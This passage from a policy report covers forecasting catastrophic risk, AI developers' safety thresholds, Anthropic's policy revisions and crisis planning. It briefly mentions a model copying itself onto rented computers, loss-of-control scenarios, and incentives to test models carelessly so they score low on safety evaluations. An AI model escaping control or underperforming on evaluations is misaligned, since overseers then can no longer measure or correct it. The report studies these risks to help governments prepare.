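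The largest gap is in the estimate of the loss. A figure of $100 trillion treats extinction as one very bad year, after which people could rebuild. If officials instead valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, the loss would be 80 times as large, and the break-even probability for the $50 billion measure would fall from 0.5% to about 0.006%. If they also counted people who would otherwise have been born, the break-even probability would fall much further. At some point the formula would justify nearly any precaution against nearly any risk of extinction. Sarma and colleagues make this criticism of the usual argument for preparing early, since anyone can use a small chance of catastrophe to defend one more safety expense.

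No forecaster can settle how much a life or a future generation is worth. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. But they can use the arithmetic to see whether they disagree about the risk, the measure or the value of what it protects.

### Giving officials a number, a recommendation or both

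Advisers can do this arithmetic for an official and tell her what to do, as Sencer did in his 1976 memo on swine flu. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether people follow such advice more readily than they act on a probability alone. They had 240 American students play 100 rounds of a game. In each round, a student could pay for complete protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Because protection always worked, the best rule was to pay whenever the probability of a loss exceeded the cost of protection divided by the loss.

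For half the students, protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the probability was above 75%. The probability changed every round and averaged 50%, so a student who knew only the average did best by not buying it. Governments considering an expensive precaution are in a similar position, because doing nothing is the default and they need a reason to act. The table shows how often these students made the best choice.

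| What students saw each round | Took the risk when that was best | Paid when that was best |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 77% | 22% |
| The probability | 81% | 88% |
| A recommendation | 86% | 62% |
| Both | 83% | 82% |

The probability was much better than a recommendation at getting students to leave the default, though slightly worse at keeping them on it. Bolton and Katok trace the difference to false alarms. Students who had followed advice to pay and then seen no loss became less willing to follow the next warning. False alarms also weakened the effect of probabilities, but less, presumably because a student who reads "80%" expects no loss one time in five. In a second study, Bolton and Katok found that explaining to students how the advice was calculated did not make up for leaving out the probability.

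The stakes were tiny, since losing 100 tokens cost a student ten cents. Losses were also frequent and students saw the result at once, whereas officials don't get 100 attempts at handling a pandemic. The experiment is therefore better evidence about flood warnings than about extinction risks. Still, giving students both the probability and the advice captured most of the benefit of each, and an adviser can give both by adding one sentence.

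Ho and colleagues, who found that most readers misjudged the IPCC's probability words, also tried defining the words by how people use them. This raised the share of estimates inside the defined range from about a quarter to 41–50%. Part of that gain comes from wider ranges, which are easier to hit. Ho and colleagues defined "very likely" as 65–100% or 75–100%, depending on the method, while the IPCC uses 90–100%. Their range for "very unlikely" was 0–15%, which covers both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. An official with a break-even probability of 0.5% could not use that term alone to decide, so forecasts of rare disasters need a number beside the word.

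A range or chart can show how uncertain the number is. For *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed inflation forecasts in six formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. Both groups found a single line easiest to read, but about half the public thought it showed little uncertainty, though it gave no information about uncertainty. A fan chart adds shaded bands around the line to show, for example, where inflation should fall 70% and 90% of the time. About half the public could read a probability from a fan chart, compared with 17% from a plain range. People also misread charts with a dot for each forecaster's best guess, often taking them to show low uncertainty. Charts of individual experts' AI extinction estimates have much the same form.

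McMahon and colleagues then tested what happens when a forecast is wrong, using 1,600 observations from members of the public. Participants predicted inflation, saw a central bank's forecast as either a line or a fan chart, and revised their predictions. They then learned that inflation had missed the forecast. At first, people who saw the fan chart stayed about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than people who saw only the line. After a large miss that pushed inflation up and away from the bank's longer-term forecast, they were about 0.25 points closer to it. Once the bank updated its forecast, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

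In 2025, astronomers told officials early on that the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 might rise and then fall sharply. Inflation forecasts are checked against actual inflation every year. A fan chart of extinction risk would look just as scientific, but nobody could find out whether its bands were too narrow.

### Forecasts that depend on the policy

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a forecast rarely shows what their choices would change. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a treaty would lower it to 10% or leave it at 20%. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if a certain policy is adopted.

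A pair of conditional forecasts, one with a policy and one without, supplies the part of the break-even formula that is usually missing, which is how much the policy reduces the risk. If forecasters put the chance of a $100 trillion disaster at 3% without a licensing law and 2.7% with it, the law removes a tenth of the risk and reduces expected losses by $300 billion. The MIT and Queensland panel came close to this when its experts rated each AI risk with and without practical safeguards, but "practical safeguards" is too broad to help a legislator choose which bill to support.

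Forecasts of the risk with and without a law are easy to misread, because governments don't pass laws at random. Suppose Congress would pass a strict AI law only after a serious accident. If there is an accident, the risk of disaster is 6% without the law and 5.4% with it. If there isn't, the risk is 2% without the law and would be 1.8% with it. The law would remove a tenth of the risk either way. But forecasters asked for the risk if the law passes and if it doesn't would answer 5.4% and 2%, and an official might conclude that the law nearly triples the danger. To avoid this, she has to ask how much the law would change the risk in the same circumstances.

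Conditional forecasts can also show where people disagree. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers and governments can change the odds of an AI disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in arguing about how to build AI instead of whether to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that choices matter but reads Amodei as thinking that measures within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take a slowdown of many years and probably an international agreement. If each gave a probability of disaster under a slowdown in the United States alone and another under a slowdown required by treaty, a legislator could see what they dispute.

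Language models drafted the review by Sarma and colleagues, who directed, checked and revised the work. The review gives advice but reports no experiment, so it can't show that officials would act on conditional forecasts more often. The researchers also recommend planning for several possible futures at once. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and governments could do the same for very fast progress in AI. Some investments, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, are useful on nearly any timeline, while others, such as strict near-term safety requirements, make sense mainly if powerful AI is close. Officials should say so when they adopt measures of the second kind.

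Officials would watch for agreed signs that such plans need revisiting. Sarma and colleagues suggest looking for AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or that automates more than half of AI research. Either would mean that assumptions based on slow progress need revising. Sarma and colleagues also match the sign to the policy, so that security rules depend on what AI can do and help for displaced workers depends on changes in jobs and wages.

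But they advise against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. They argue that people can't specify the right thresholds in advance, will dispute what crossing one means, and need to fit the response to the circumstances. The asteroid network avoided these problems in 2025, but it was measuring one well-understood quantity, and its automatic response was only a letter.

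### Thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

AI developers have tried automatic responses anyway. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to add specific safeguards if one of its models reaches a specific dangerous ability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

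Almost none of these thresholds is a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers mostly use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk, which leaves out factors such as how many people want to misuse it. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it hasn't said what probability of that harm it would accept, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it 0% on that point. Other thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift," meaning real help to someone making a weapon, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* judges too vague to enforce consistently.

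In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) looked for limits that could apply to every company, starting from state laws in California and New York. Those laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They compared the dollar figure with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The comparison is loose because the laws' figure is for a single incident. But if a regulator limited the extra damage from an AI model to $1 billion a year, a 0.2% rise in the cost of cybercrime would reach the limit. Nobody could detect such a small change when the total is uncertain by hundreds of billions of dollars.

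Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a trigger that testers can observe. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network while processing no more than a fixed amount of text. No model released before 2026 had done this. By the time they published the proposal in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so the leading models had already passed the lowest threshold.

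A model that can finish the attack 5% of the time would fail every attempt in about 60% of such tests if they had ten attempts, but in only about 8% if they had 50. To avoid acting on one lucky result, Anterola and colleagues would wait until the lower end of the statistical range for the success rate is above zero, but with the formula they chose, a single success is enough. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

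### How AI thresholds compare with the asteroid's

The same basic questions apply to any threshold, whether for asteroids or AI.

| | Asteroid notice | Developers' if-then commitments | Proposed shared hacking limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 1% chance of impact | An ability the developer defines | A completed simulated attack |
| Who measures it | Three centers, separately | Mostly the developer | Outside testers could |
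| Who must act | The warning network | The developer | The developer, but nobody could enforce it yet |
| First step | A letter to the UN | Stronger safeguards or a delay | Stronger safeguards |

Each asteroid center could check the others' work, and astronomers gained nothing by getting a particular answer. AI companies usually choose and run their own tests, so outsiders depend on them to report problems. Anthropic has disclosed that in 2024 it found it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's best performance. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

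AI thresholds are also more expensive to act on, because a company whose model crosses one may have to hold back a product it has spent heavily on. Legal enforcement doesn't yet change this much. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's law penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a shared standard. A company with a weak framework therefore has less to comply with.

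Anthropic's experience shows how a threshold can fail even when the company takes it seriously. In May 2025 it acted on one of its own thresholds by adding safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) describes the later results as a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

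It became harder to rule out that models had reached another threshold, for AI that can do AI research, and Anthropic said its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Cost was also a problem, and the company judged that one developer alone might be unable to put in place the safeguards for its highest levels.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The original version had committed it to pause development if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards. The new one separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets some safety goals that, "rather than being hard commitments," are targets on which the company will publicly grade itself. Anthropic blamed unclear evidence, slow government action and requirements that no single company could meet. A skeptic would add that the company loosened the rule as it became harder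 to follow. These explanations can both be true, and because the company controls the rule, outsiders can't easily separate them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was the ninth version in less than three years, although several of the changes were minor.

Companies can also game a threshold. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public ranking, where a high score was good for business. A company facing a safety threshold would instead have an incentive to test its model carelessly and get a low score. Partly for this reason, Anterola and colleagues fix the amount of text that models can process in their hacking test, since models got up to 59% further when they could process ten times as much. Tests can also become too easy. Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Murray and colleagues used as an indicator, no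 longer separates the best models, because they solve about 93% of it.

The extinction estimate would make an even worse trigger, because the tournament's median superforecaster and median AI expert would be on opposite sides of a 1% threshold, and no new observation could quickly resolve their disagreement.

A company can also act without a threshold. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Lifland's group estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei also promised that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop," but he didn't say what evidence would change the company's mind or name anyone outside it who would judge.

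Some of Dario Amodei's proposals would leave less of the measuring to companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists evaluators who would work inside companies with employee-level access, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophe. Someone would still have to define "significant," and a company might reasonably contest the definition in court.

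### Planning for a crisis without agreeing on its probability

Somebody has to be ready to respond when a threshold is crossed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments work out what they would need to do in many possible AI crises instead of ranking the crises by likelihood. For example, officials could ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers today, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency would have the legal power to shut the computers down. They could answer these questions without knowing whether the chance of such an escape is 0.1% or 10%.

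Britain's risk register shows why ranking can mislead. Pandemic flu was long its top risk, but the plans for it didn't anticipate a virus that spreads through people without symptoms. The assessment behind the register also excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than one in 100,000 per year. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI extinction, spread evenly to 2100, is about one in 20,000 per year, so even that would meet the minimum likelihood. The two-year limit would still exclude a danger that most forecasters place later.

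To test the method, Mengesha and colleagues collected scenarios for AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-assisted biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. They varied three yes-or-no features of the scenarios, such as whether someone intended the harm, so the list wouldn't contain only the most familiar threats. They then rated whether each government capability would help, whether officials could use it in time, and whether it might do harm.

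An official can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A cautious one might want only capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire. Another might fund whatever the worst cases require, as insurance. The power to mobilize institutions quickly and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that result holds, officials who disagree about the probability of disaster, or about how much risk to tolerate, could still agree on what to prepare first.

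The result is very tentative because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it had listed, with at most two ratings each, and did the rating itself. The method also replaces one kind of judgment with another, because someone still has to guess whether a capability would work. But these guesses are about agencies and laws that exist now, and officials could test many of them in an exercise.

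Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies have also started preparing for a worst case. A government that waits for a disaster before making its own plan might have to rely on the companies' plans. In the pilot, loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes, so lacking one could defeat the whole response. Most of the capabilities also had to be prepared before a crisis began.
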